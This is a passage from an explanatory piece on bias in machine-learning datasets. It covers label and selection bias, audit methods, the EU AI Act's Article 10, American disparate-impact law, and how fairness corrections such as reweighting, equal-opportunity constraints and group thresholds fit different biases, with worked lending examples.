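Ceccon and colleagues interpret Adult's separation difference as a sign of label bias, but that interpretation is harder to accept. Married people in that dataset are much more likely to earn over $50,000, so a model will give them higher scores. Unmarried high earners will then often score below married low earners, which makes the cross-group difference large even if every recorded income is right.

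Uninformative features can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of two groups with long and short credit histories, all the labels were correct and 60 percent of each group repaid. If ties count as half, the AUC is 0.875 in group A and 0.70 in group B, and the separation difference is 0.09. A bank would be wrong to conclude from this difference that its staff had mislabelled group B.

Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that biased data may be impossible to distinguish from accurate data that record real differences. They also set no thresholds for excessive bias, so the profile is better for comparing datasets than for approving one.

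### What outside evidence adds

Finding out whether labels are wrong requires comparing them with evidence from outside the dataset. The bank could draw 200 recorded defaults at random from each group and check them against bank statements. Suppose 10 in group A and 40 in group B turn out to be repayments. The estimated error rates are 5 and 20 percent, with margins of error of about 3 and 6 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

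These rates are shares of recorded defaults, but the flip factor f is a share of the people who really repaid. If group B's files contain 600 defaults and 400 repayments, about 120 of the defaults were really repayments. Assuming the recorded repayments are all correct, staff mislabelled 120 of 520 repayers, or 23 percent. The bank should also check a sample of the recorded repayments, because staff may have recorded some defaulters as repayers.

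A relabelled sample is only as accurate as its new labels. The radiologist who checked the X-ray reports, for example, could find only the software's mistakes.

When nobody can establish the right label, comparing the chosen label with a second outcome may help. Ceccon and colleagues advise developers to look for several possible labels and evaluate each one. Researchers exposed the problem with using medical cost as a label by comparing it with counts of chronic illness. The comparison is most useful if the two labels come from different processes. For example, arrest and conviction records both begin with police work, but a survey of crime victims doesn't.

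To find out who is missing from its files, the bank needs figures on the population it will serve, because relabelling and second outcomes can't show this. The representation difference compares the two groups only with each other, so it is 0.78 whenever one group supplies 89 percent of the records. If that group also makes up 89 percent of future applicants, neither group is underrepresented. National statistics may be the wrong comparison for a bank that lends in one city.

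### Auditing labels with and without correct ones

Parikh and colleagues developed a way to look for label bias in the outlines that annotators draw around faces, cells or skin lesions. They adapted a method called confident learning, which looks for labels that a model confidently contradicts:

1. The auditor splits the images into five parts, trains a model on four and uses it to predict which pixels in the fifth lie inside the outline. Repeating this for each part gives every image predictions from a model that never trained on it.
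2. The auditor averages the model's confidence in "inside" over the pixels that annotators labelled "inside", and does the same for "outside". These averages serve as thresholds.
3. A pixel counts as a suspected error if the model contradicts its label with a confidence at or above the threshold for the predicted label.
4. For each image, the auditor divides the number of suspected errors by the area inside either the annotator's outline or the model's. The group's error rate is the average over its images.

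The direction of the errors is also informative. If annotators left out many pixels that the model includes in the object, their outlines may be too small.

In a test of the method, shrinking the outlines of a quarter of the women's faces raised the suspected error rate for women from 3.1 to 9.3 percent, and shrinking half of them raised it to 15 percent. The rate for men stayed near 3 percent. The audit also correctly indicated that the women's outlines were too small.

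It worked less well when nearly all the women's outlines were wrong. The table compares the audit that used the recorded outlines with a check of the model's predictions against the correct outlines.

| Women's outlines shrunk | Suspected errors, recorded outlines, both sexes | Disagreement with correct outlines, women | Disagreement with correct outlines, men |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 percent | 2.3 percent | 1.8 percent |
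| 25 percent | 5.1 percent | 2.7 percent | 2.0 percent |
| 50 percent | 7.6 percent | 7.0 percent | 2.2 percent |
| 75 percent | 6.2 percent | 15.4 percent | 2.1 percent |
| All | 3.1 percent | 18.4 percent | 2.2 percent |

When most of the women's outlines are too small, the model learns to draw small outlines too, and its outlines no longer differ from the annotators'. Comparing the model's outlines with correct ones then reveals the problem clearly. When only a quarter of the outlines are wrong, the model still draws most faces properly, and this comparison reveals little. The two audits therefore complement each other, and even a small set of verified labels is valuable when an auditor suspects that a whole group's labels are wrong.

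Natural differences in annotation were harder to interpret. On images of cells, the researchers gave one group looser outlines that differed in about 4 percent of pixels, and that group's suspected error rate hardly changed. On images of skin lesions, the suspected error rate was 27.2 percent for darker skin and 13.9 percent for lighter skin before the researchers altered anything. Annotators may have outlined the lesions on darker skin less accurately, or those images may be harder for a model. The separation difference is ambiguous in the same way, and Parikh and colleagues recommend expert checks before anyone decides which group has the better labels.

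### Datasheets for datasets

Many causes of bias are easier to find by asking how people made the dataset. Manufacturers of electronic components supply datasheets with test results and recommended uses, and *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes that dataset creators do something similar. The paper's questions cover why the dataset exists, what it contains, how people collected and labelled it, what others should use it for, and who maintains it.

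Several questions directly concern bias, including whether the records are a sample, how anyone checked that the sample was representative, how subgroups are identified and how large each one is. Others cover missing information, known errors and who labelled the data. The researchers worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and don't want software to answer them, because they want dataset creators to think about their choices, ideally before collecting any data.

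A datasheet for the medical cost algorithm's data would have stated that the label was total spending. A reader who knew that Black patients often receive less care might then have seen the problem. But the datasheet wouldn't have had to estimate how much less the system spent on equally sick Black patients. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets aren't meant to prove a dataset's composition or show that a label measures the right thing. Datasheets also don't require error rates for each group or a measure of proxies. Ceccon and colleagues suggest attaching a Data Bias Profile, which would add numbers, though these come with uncertainties.

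Even good documentation depends on the judgement of the people who write it. The researchers' example datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild reports that most of the people are male, most are white and under 2 percent are 20 or younger. Those figures come from a later study because the original release had no data on subgroups. The datasheet also has to say whether the dataset's composition could lead to unfair treatment. The answer begins, "There is minimal risk for harm: the data was already public." That addresses privacy more than the risk that a face recognition system will work badly for people who rarely appear in the pictures.

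Companies may be reluctant to write down what they know. Gebru and colleagues found that product teams tended to skip a datasheet's legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so they spread the questions throughout the datasheet. They also warn that a datasheet can expose its creator to legal risk.

### Disparities that disappear when jobs are pooled

An auditor who can't inspect the data can still examine a model's decisions, but the result depends on how the auditor groups them. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million job applications that the company pymetrics screened between 2018 and 2022. The applications came from 3.4 million people and covered 1,746 positions at 156 employers.

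Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees in the role from random people in its database. The label recorded who already had the job, not who would do it well, so it could reflect an employer's past hiring. But the company tried to remove bias from each model.

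Under the American four-fifths test, a group shows signs of adverse impact if its selection rate is below 0.8 times that of the most selected group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the test.

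But the guidelines apply to individual jobs, so Bommasani and colleagues tested each position with at least 30 applicants who reported their race. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6 percent of positions and against Asian applicants in 5.3 percent. Without the correction for false alarms from testing hundreds of positions, the shares would be 17.6 and 8.5 percent. Black applicants sent about a quarter of their applications to the positions with adverse impact.

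Both results can be true. Suppose ten jobs, each with its own model, attract 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Nine of the models recommend 60 from each group, but the tenth recommends 60 from group A and 30 from group B, a ratio of 0.5. Across all ten jobs, the models recommend 600 people from group A and 570 from group B, a ratio of 0.95. Pooling can also hide disparities when the model for one job favours men and the model for another favours women.

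If every group had passed at the rate of the most selected group in the positions with adverse impact, 11,513 more applications from Black candidates and 29,320 more from Asian candidates would have passed. About 60 percent of applicants didn't report their race, and the researchers think they probably undercounted the problem. They couldn't measure how well anyone would have done the job, and adverse impact isn't necessarily illegal. The researchers also couldn't identify the cause, which could be the choice of employees in the training data, a proxy in the games or something else.

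Testing each job separately can also hide that the same people are being rejected repeatedly. Among people who applied for ten positions screened by pymetrics models, 4 percent were recommended for none, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An applicant rejected by one model was more likely to be rejected by the next. By contrast, in an experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms, the rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

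Analysing the stages of a hiring process together can also hide disparities. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined Barcelona's public employment agency, where women were 51.5 percent of registered jobseekers and 49.8 percent of those hired. That difference was not statistically significant, but an audit of the separate stages found five disparities, which arose from the mix of vacancies, the keywords that staff chose, the software's filters, manual shortlisting and employers' choices.

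### The EU's duty to examine data

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the data used to train, validate and test "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used in hiring and credit scoring. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Providers, which are mainly the companies that develop these systems, must also examine the data for biases likely to "lead to discrimination prohibited under Union law" and take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce them.

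Representativeness is about who is in the data, and freedom from error covers faulty labels. Data that accurately record unequal conditions might satisfy both requirements, but the provider would still have to consider whether using them could lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 10 singles out systems whose outputs influence their future inputs, as in predictive policing. It prescribes no measure or threshold. Ceccon and colleagues hope the Data Bias Profile can help companies comply, but a low separation difference wouldn't prove that the labels were right.

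Nearly all the tests described above require knowing who belongs to which group. European data protection law forbids companies to process information on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. This ban doesn't cover sex or age. The original AI Act let providers of high-risk systems use the restricted information to detect and correct bias, but only when strictly necessary. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They also had to restrict access to the information and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

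In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending this permission to companies that develop or use any AI system or model, according to a Council of the EU document. Europe's data protection authorities responded that such processing should remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the final law widens the permission, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the new Article 4a allows the processing only on an exceptional basis.

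That law is the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. It also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to begin on 2 August 2026. According to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), the duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for many of the systems that the Act lists by use, such as hiring tools. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices, they begin on 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, Article 10 does not yet bind the providers of these systems, but European discrimination law still applies to decisions the systems inform.

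Critics disagree about what is wrong with the amendment. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects that the delay leaves people without important safeguards for longer and that the new rules weaken or complicate the protection of sensitive data. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes mostly cosmetic.

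### American law after the retreat from disparate impact

The United States has no general federal counterpart to Article 10. Companies there have a legal reason to look for bias in their data mainly because they risk discrimination claims, and the kind of claim depends on the source of the bias. Eboigbe argued in 2026 that coded rules, skewed data and untested design choices fall under different legal theories.

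A coded rule is the simplest case. If a program like the one at St George's Hospital deducted points from women, an American court could treat that as disparate treatment. Skewed data usually involve no rule about a group and no intention to harm it, so a plaintiff would normally have to claim disparate impact. An untested threshold or other design choice could also support such a claim, especially if an alternative would have served the business equally well and harmed the group less. Any retreat from disparate-impact liability therefore protects companies with skewed data or careless designs more than those with openly discriminatory rules.

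Federal policy has moved in that direction. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact liability. In 2026, Bommasani and colleagues considered its effect on employment law unclear. The order can't repeal Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal statute against job discrimination, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims even if agencies don't. Lenders' position has changed more because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2026 rule excludes disparate-impact claims under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. However, the rule faces a lawsuit, and other laws still allow such claims against lenders.

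Some states and cities have stricter rules. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex obligations for employers that screen candidates with AI. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to commission bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results. But *Applied and Filtered* cites a 2024 study in which only 5 percent of 391 employers had posted an audit, and 96 percent of the posted audits reported ratios above 0.8. Because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers them, it is hard to know how many broke it.

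The city's guidance also lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine the data. Bommasani and colleagues want auditors to test each position separately. An auditor who followed the city's example with the pymetrics data would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and found nothing wrong.

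## Which correction suits which bias

Once a bank knows that staff mislabelled a fifth of a group's repayers, or that a third of the group's repayers are missing from its files, it has to choose a mitigation method. This is a change to the data, the training or the model's outputs intended to reduce disparities between groups. Each method relies on an assumption about how the disparity arose, so a method that corrects one kind of bias can do harm when the disparity comes from another kind.

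### What the methods change

| Method | What it changes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Adds people, outcomes or features | The new records supply what the old ones lack |
| Reweighting | Makes some records count for more in training | The records are right, but some kinds are too scarce |
| Relabelling, or choosing another label | Replaces the outcome that the model learns to predict | Someone can measure the true outcome better |
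| Constrained training | Considers only models that treat groups equally by some measure | The best model would meet that measure on the available data |
| Group-specific thresholds | Turns scores into decisions differently for each group | The scores rank people correctly within each group |
| Removing group information | Stops the model's internal representation from revealing a person's group | The model doesn't need that information |

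If the labels are wrong, the bank needs better ones, as the developers of the medical cost algorithm did, rather than more records of the same kind. Reweighting doesn't change any labels. A mistake about a person whose record has a weight of 1.5 counts as one and a half mistakes, so training gives more priority to avoiding it.

A bank can apply group-specific thresholds after training, even to a model it can't retrain. Favier and colleagues observe that undoing either label bias or selection bias keeps people in the same order within their group, so it amounts to using a different threshold for each group. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people with at least an 80 percent chance of repaying. If staff mislabelled a fifth of group B's repayers as defaulters, the matching threshold for the recorded probability is 64 percent. If instead a third of group B's repayers are missing from the records,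 it is 73 percent. An applicant from group B with a recorded probability of 72 percent should get the loan in the first case but not in the second. The records may fit both explanations, in which case the bank can't tell from them which threshold is right.

Like a lender that includes race in its model, a bank that sets such thresholds risks a claim of disparate treatment.

### One rule, four sets of records

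Whether constrained training works depends on whether the best model looks fair on biased records. In the earlier example, each of two groups has 1,200 applicants, and people with strong files repay 90 percent of the time and people with weak files 10 percent. If the bank lends to anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying, its best rule is to approve every strong file and refuse every weak one. To check whether this rule looks fair, the table applies it to group A's records and to the three versions of group B's.

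| | Group A | Group B, a fifth of repayers mislabelled | Group B, a third of repayers missing | Group B, really repays less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 50 percent | 50 percent | 42 percent | 38 percent |
| Recorded repayers approved | 90 percent | 90 percent | 90 percent | 84 percent |
| Recorded defaulters approved | 10 percent | 23 percent | 10 percent | 6 percent |

Mislabelling doesn't change who is in the records, so the approval rates still match. But some approved repayers are recorded as defaulters, which raises the last figure to 23 percent. Missing records don't affect the defaulters, but they make strong files scarcer, which lowers group B's approval rate.

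The best rule therefore satisfies demographic parity, which compares the first row, when labels are wrong but not when repayers are missing. It satisfies equalised odds, which requires both the second and third rows to match, only when repayers are missing. It satisfies equal opportunity, which compares only the second row, in both cases. If group B really repays less often, the rule fails all three measures, and imposing any of them would lead the bank to use a different rule.

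### When equal opportunity recovers the best model

Blum and Stangl prove a general version of this result. They assume that:

- The best model approves the same share of each group.
- It is wrong about the same share e of people in each group, and its errors are spread evenly.
- Group A's records are correct, and the losses and mislabelling in group B's depend only on the true outcome.
- The model can use group membership or infer it, and has as much data as it needs.

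The first two assumptions imply that the groups have equal base rates. Let r be group B's share of the population, k₊ and k₋ the shares of its positive and negative records that survive, and f the share of the surviving positives with a wrong label. The model with the fewest recorded errors that also meets equal opportunity is then the truly best model if:

(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₊(1 − 2f) − e k₋] > 0

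(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)k₋ − e k₊(1 − 2f)] > 0

The first inequality means that the best model makes fewer recorded errors than a model that refuses everyone, and the second means that it makes fewer than a model that approves everyone. Blum and Stangl prove that no other model needs checking. In both inequalities, the first term comes from group A and is always positive, while the second term comes from group B and may be negative.

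If staff had mislabelled half of the group B applicants who repaid, instead of a fifth, only 45 percent of the group's applicants with strong files would appear to have repaid, so an ordinary model would reject the whole group.

| Rule | Recorded errors | True errors | Meets equal opportunity on the records? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve strong files in both groups | 480 | 240 | Yes |
| Approve strong files in group A, refuse all of group B | 420 | 720 | No |
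| Refuse everyone | 900 | 1,200 | Yes |
| Approve everyone | 1,500 | 1,200 | Yes |

Ordinary training picks the second rule because it has the fewest recorded errors. The constraint excludes that rule because it approves 90 percent of group A's repayers and none of group B's. Under the constraint, the bank could refuse all of group B only if it also refused all of group A, where the labels are right and the mistake would be expensive. Constrained training therefore picks the first rule, which is the best one.

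This works because group A is large enough to outweigh the errors in group B. If group B made up 90 percent of applicants, the first expression would be −0.01 and refusing everyone would score better. If group B makes up at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, both inequalities hold however severe the bias is.

In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) prove that the two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They also relax the assumption that errors are evenly spread. The error rate may vary from person to person if it stays below a limit, or the data can have any distribution if the model is allowed to abstain on uncertain cases.

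Blum and Stangl find that the other methods recover the best model less often. Equalised odds can correct for missing records but not for wrong labels. Reweighting group B's positives so that they make up the same share as in group A works for either problem alone, but can fail when both occur. Suppose 25 percent of group A repay, and in group B 100 people repay and 300 default. If the bank loses 200 of group B's defaulters' records and mislabels 50 of its repayers, its files for the group contain 50 repayments and 150 defaults. The recorded repayment rate is still 25 percent, so reweighting changes nothing, although half of the repayers have the wrong label.

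They also consider demographic parity inadequate for every kind of bias they study. That seems too pessimistic when only the labels are biased, because the best rule still approves half of each group and so satisfies demographic parity.

The theorem is good evidence that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate, contrary to the common belief that fairness always reduces accuracy. It is less useful in practice because it assumes that the true repayment rates are equal across groups, and a bank that sees a lower rate in one group usually doesn't know whether they are.

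### Why parity can overshoot

Requiring equal approval rates can overcorrect, as in the example of the missing repayers. Group B's files now contain 420 strong applications and 580 weak ones. To approve half of them, as in group A, the bank has to approve all the strong files and 80 weak ones. If it applies the same policy to all 1,200 real applicants from group B, it will approve about 57 percent of them, compared with 50 percent of group A. About 83 of these loans will go to people with weak files, of whom roughly 75 will default.

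Favier and colleagues prove that this is a general problem. Suppose the groups have the same true rate of positive outcomes, but selection removed positive cases more often than negative ones in only one group. Even a model that predicts each person's true probability of a positive outcome will then show a gap between the groups on the biased records, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. Training a model to close that gap moves it away from the correct model.

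Their proof explains an earlier experiment by Wick and colleagues, who created fair artificial data and then added increasing amounts of each bias. Methods designed to achieve parity handled label bias, but most overcorrected under selection bias. The exception measured parity on a separate, unbiased, unlabeled sample. A bank that keeps the files of refused applicants has a similar sample.

When Favier and colleagues ran their own simulations, a method designed to achieve parity during training again did well on label bias but overcorrected for selection bias. Reweighting, which in theory suits selection bias, did worse on it than predicted. They can't fully explain this, but suspect that the random forest they used responds weakly to weights.

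### The cost of correcting a real difference

In all three versions of group B's records, 40 percent of people repaid, compared with 50 percent in group A. Someone who looked only at those two figures might count each of group B's repayers one and a half times to make the rates equal. The table shows the repayment probabilities that a model would then learn for group B. The true values are 90 and 10 percent in every row.

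| What happened to group B | Strong files | Weak files |
|---|---|---|
| A third of repayers' records are missing | 90 percent | 10 percent |
| Staff mislabelled a fifth of repayers | 79 percent | 12 percent |
| Nothing: the group really repays less often | 93 percent | 14 percent |

The weight corrects exactly for the missing records but only partly for the wrong labels, because it can't turn a recorded default back into a repayment. If group B's repayment rate really is lower, the weight makes everyone in the group look safer than they are.

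Suppose a bank earns $80 on each repaid loan and loses $920 on each default, so it breaks even when 92 percent of borrowers repay. Only 90 percent of people with strong files repay, so the bank should refuse even them. After the unnecessary correction, it lends to 450 people in group B with strong files. The 405 who repay earn it $32,400, and the 45 who default cost it $41,400, for a net loss of $9,000. The bank still refuses people in group A who have the same files and the same chance of repaying.

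Leaving the records uncorrected is no safer as a general policy. If the repayers really are missing, the uncorrected records show a repayment rate of 86 percent for group B's strong files. A bank that lends only at 88 percent or above would then refuse all 600 of these applicants, 540 of whom would have repaid.

The best-known reweighting method, by Kamiran and Calders, adjusts both groups instead of one. In the example of the missing repayers, it gives strong files in either group an estimated 88 percent probability of repayment. This treats the groups equally but slightly understates everyone's chances, because group A's records needed no correction. Favier and colleagues show that the method exactly reverses a selection bias only if the overall share of positive outcomes in the records is right.

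### Removing group information from the model

A neural network turns each input into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which its last layer makes the prediction. Fair representation learning is meant to remove information about group membership from that list while keeping everything else. In a common version, a second network is trained to predict each person's group from the list, and the main network is adjusted until it predicts the label well but the second network can't predict the group. Researchers first developed the approach to enforce demographic parity. Others later used it to improve accuracy for disadvantaged groups, with mixed results.

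Jones and colleagues prove that the second aim is impossible when the training data and the deployment data have the same distribution. They want the method to be effective, meaning that it removes group information an ordinary model would have kept, and harmless, meaning that it loses nothing that helps to predict the label in deployment. For a photograph of a skin lesion, the proof runs roughly as follows:

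1. A well-trained ordinary model uses the colour of the surrounding skin only if colour helps to predict the training labels once the lesion is known.
2. The method can therefore be effective only if skin colour helps in the training data.
3. The method is harmless only if skin colour doesn't help in the deployment data.
4. If both datasets have the same distribution, skin colour helps in both or in neither, so the method can't be effective and harmless at once.

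The proof's first step describes an ideal model with unlimited data. Real networks sometimes pick up irrelevant details, and removing these might help. The proof also doesn't show how much the method reduces accuracy, and it isn't an objection to someone who wants demographic parity for its own sake and accepts a less accurate model.

The way models are tested explains some of the disappointing results from corrections that withhold information. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test records, so both contain the same bias. Jones and Glocker conclude that withholding information from a model can only hurt its performance in such a test. Withholding it can help only if the information predicts the label for a spurious reason that will disappear in deployment.

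Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retina photographs. With ordinary random splits, removing group information left accuracy about the same or reduced it. They then added a presentation, prevalence or annotation disparity to one group's training images and tested the models on the original data.

The effect of removing group information depended on subgroup separability, which is how accurately a person's group can be predicted from the image. At high separability, removal improved accuracy for the group with biased data and preserved it for the other. At low separability, it made the model substantially worse for both groups, probably because weak signs of group membership overlap with signs of disease, so the method erases some of each. The method helped mainly with presentation disparities, where the disease looks different in one group,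 and did little for differences in prevalence or labelling.

Again, the high values all came from chest X-rays, which may differ from the other images in additional ways. A hospital deploying the method would also need unbiased test data to check whether the method helps, and if it had enough of that data, it could train on it instead.

### Synthetic data with known biases

Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Bias on Demand*, avoid this problem by generating artificial people whose true abilities and outcomes they know. In one of their scenarios, college applicants' test scores differ between groups. In one version, the scores accurately reflect skills that past injustice has made unequal, which they call historical bias. In the other, the groups are equally skilled but the test understates one group's ability.

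One study compared a random forest with three alternatives: a model without the group column, group-specific thresholds that equalise approval rates, and group-specific thresholds that meet equal opportunity. Under historical bias, none of the alternatives removed the disparity on every measure.

- Deleting the group column had no effect, because the unequal scores already contained the difference.
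- Equalising approval rates reduced accuracy more as the bias grew. It also widened the gaps in equal opportunity and in the predictive value of decisions.
- Equal opportunity didn't reduce overall accuracy and also brought approval rates closer together, but it widened the gaps in predictive value.

This is expected from the theorems about unequal base rates, and the college still has to decide which inequality matters most.

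If the faulty test scores group B applicants ten points too low, a model that knows each applicant's group can learn to treat a 60 in group B like a 70 in group A. A model without the group column can't make this correction, and Baumann and colleagues find that deleting the column can introduce unfairness when a feature is less accurate for one group.

They also find that group thresholds can reduce several kinds of bias without necessarily reducing accuracy, but not when the label is a biased measurement. Blum and Stangl, by contrast, can use equal opportunity to overcome wrong labels, probably because they assume that every positive case in group B is equally likely to be mislabelled. In the simulation, the biased label lowers the whole group's scores, so the people who lose their positive label are mostly borderline cases. Those who keep it are unusually clear successes, and a rule that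 approves 90 percent of them may approve a much smaller share of all the people who deserve approval.

A bank also can't use the simulation to find out which problem it has. *ProbLog4Fairness* points out that, in this mathematical model, a label lowered by past injustice is equivalent to one lowered by faulty measurement. The records look the same in both cases, but only faulty measurement calls for new labels.

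Group thresholds can be set for equal predictive value, meaning that approved applicants in each group repay equally often. Baumann and colleagues describe cases where a lender does this most profitably by approving a small group's riskiest applicants and refusing its safest. Baumann's thesis, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), also identifies constraints that leave certain subgroups significantly worse off, and questions whether those constraints are appropriate.

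### What benchmarks reward

No method is consistently best in published comparisons. Jones and colleagues describe methods that performed best on one benchmark but did worse than ordinary training in broader tests. For example, removing group information worked on simple pictures of coloured digits but failed on more complex images.

In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) suggest that poor tuning explains part of the inconsistency. Before training, engineers choose settings such as the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and its step size. Researchers who tune these settings carefully for their own method but not for the ordinary model will exaggerate the method's advantage.

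Tan and colleagues compared a dozen methods on seven image collections, including faces and skin lesions, and tuned them all under the same rules. Most methods did not reliably beat well-tuned ordinary training. Data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of its images, gave the most dependable improvement. It reduced disparities without sacrificing accuracy, although it wasn't designed for fairness. Among models that handle both images and text, size was only weakly related to fairness.

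Some methods close a gap by treating the better-off group worse, which critics call levelling down. The figures below are invented.

| | Accuracy for group A | Accuracy for group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 90 percent | 80 percent | 10 points |
| Method 1 | 92 percent | 86 percent | 6 points |
| Method 2 | 84 percent | 82 percent | 2 points |
| Method 3 | 78 percent | 77 percent | 1 point |

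A benchmark that ranked methods by the gap alone would put Method 3 first, although it makes the model worse for everyone. Method 2 reduces group B's errors a little but increases group A's by three times as much. Only Method 1 passes the "no harm" test used by Tan and colleagues, which requires a method to reduce the gap without increasing any group's errors.

The test makes good sense for diagnosis, because missing more cancers in one group doesn't help the other. It makes less sense when an employer has a fixed number of jobs to fill, because hiring more people from one group means hiring fewer from another.

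It also depends on the test labels. When staff had mislabelled half of group B's repayers, the best lending rule made 360 recorded errors in that group, compared with 300 for refusing everyone. A no-harm test on those records would have rejected the right correction. Tan and colleagues say their datasets often mix several sources of bias, which they don't try to separate, so the benchmark can show which methods tend to work but not which method suits which bias.

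### Questions for choosing a method

The order matters here because a later correction can't make up for a wrong answer earlier on.

1. **Would a perfect prediction be worth having?** This is the Oracle Test again. If acting on a perfect prediction would still be unjust, or if nobody can find a label close enough to the outcome that matters, the organisation should drop the prediction task. A police department that can predict only where its officers will record crimes has no sound basis for deciding where to send them. Sometimes another policy meets the need better, such as offering longer loans at lower interest.
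2. **Are the labels right for each group?** The organisation should check a sample against outside evidence. If the errors are serious, it should relabel the data or choose another label before it tries anything else. If that is impossible, equal opportunity may help, but only if the true rates are plausibly equal and the errors fall more or less at random among the positive cases.
3. **Who is missing, and does their absence depend on the outcome?** If a group is merely scarce, the remedy is more records from it. If repayers are more likely than defaulters to be missing, reweighting can help, provided there is outside evidence of how many are missing. A bank could get this evidence by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It should measure approval rates on all applicants, including those with no recorded outcome.
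4. **Do the features measure both groups equally well?** If not, better features are the most direct remedy. Where the law allows it, keeping group membership in the model may also let it adjust for the difference.
5. **Is the remaining difference real?** If so, there is no error to correct, and reweighting would only distort the predictions. The organisation has to decide which measure of equality matters for this decision and who should bear the cost of meeting it. It can then change thresholds or offer extra help, and leave the predictions accurate.
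6. **Will the link between group and label disappear in deployment?** Removing group information is worth trying only if it will, and only if the inputs reveal group membership clearly.
7. **Does the method beat a well-tuned ordinary model?** The comparison should use the best available labels and report results for each group separately, so that a smaller gap can't conceal worse treatment of everyone.
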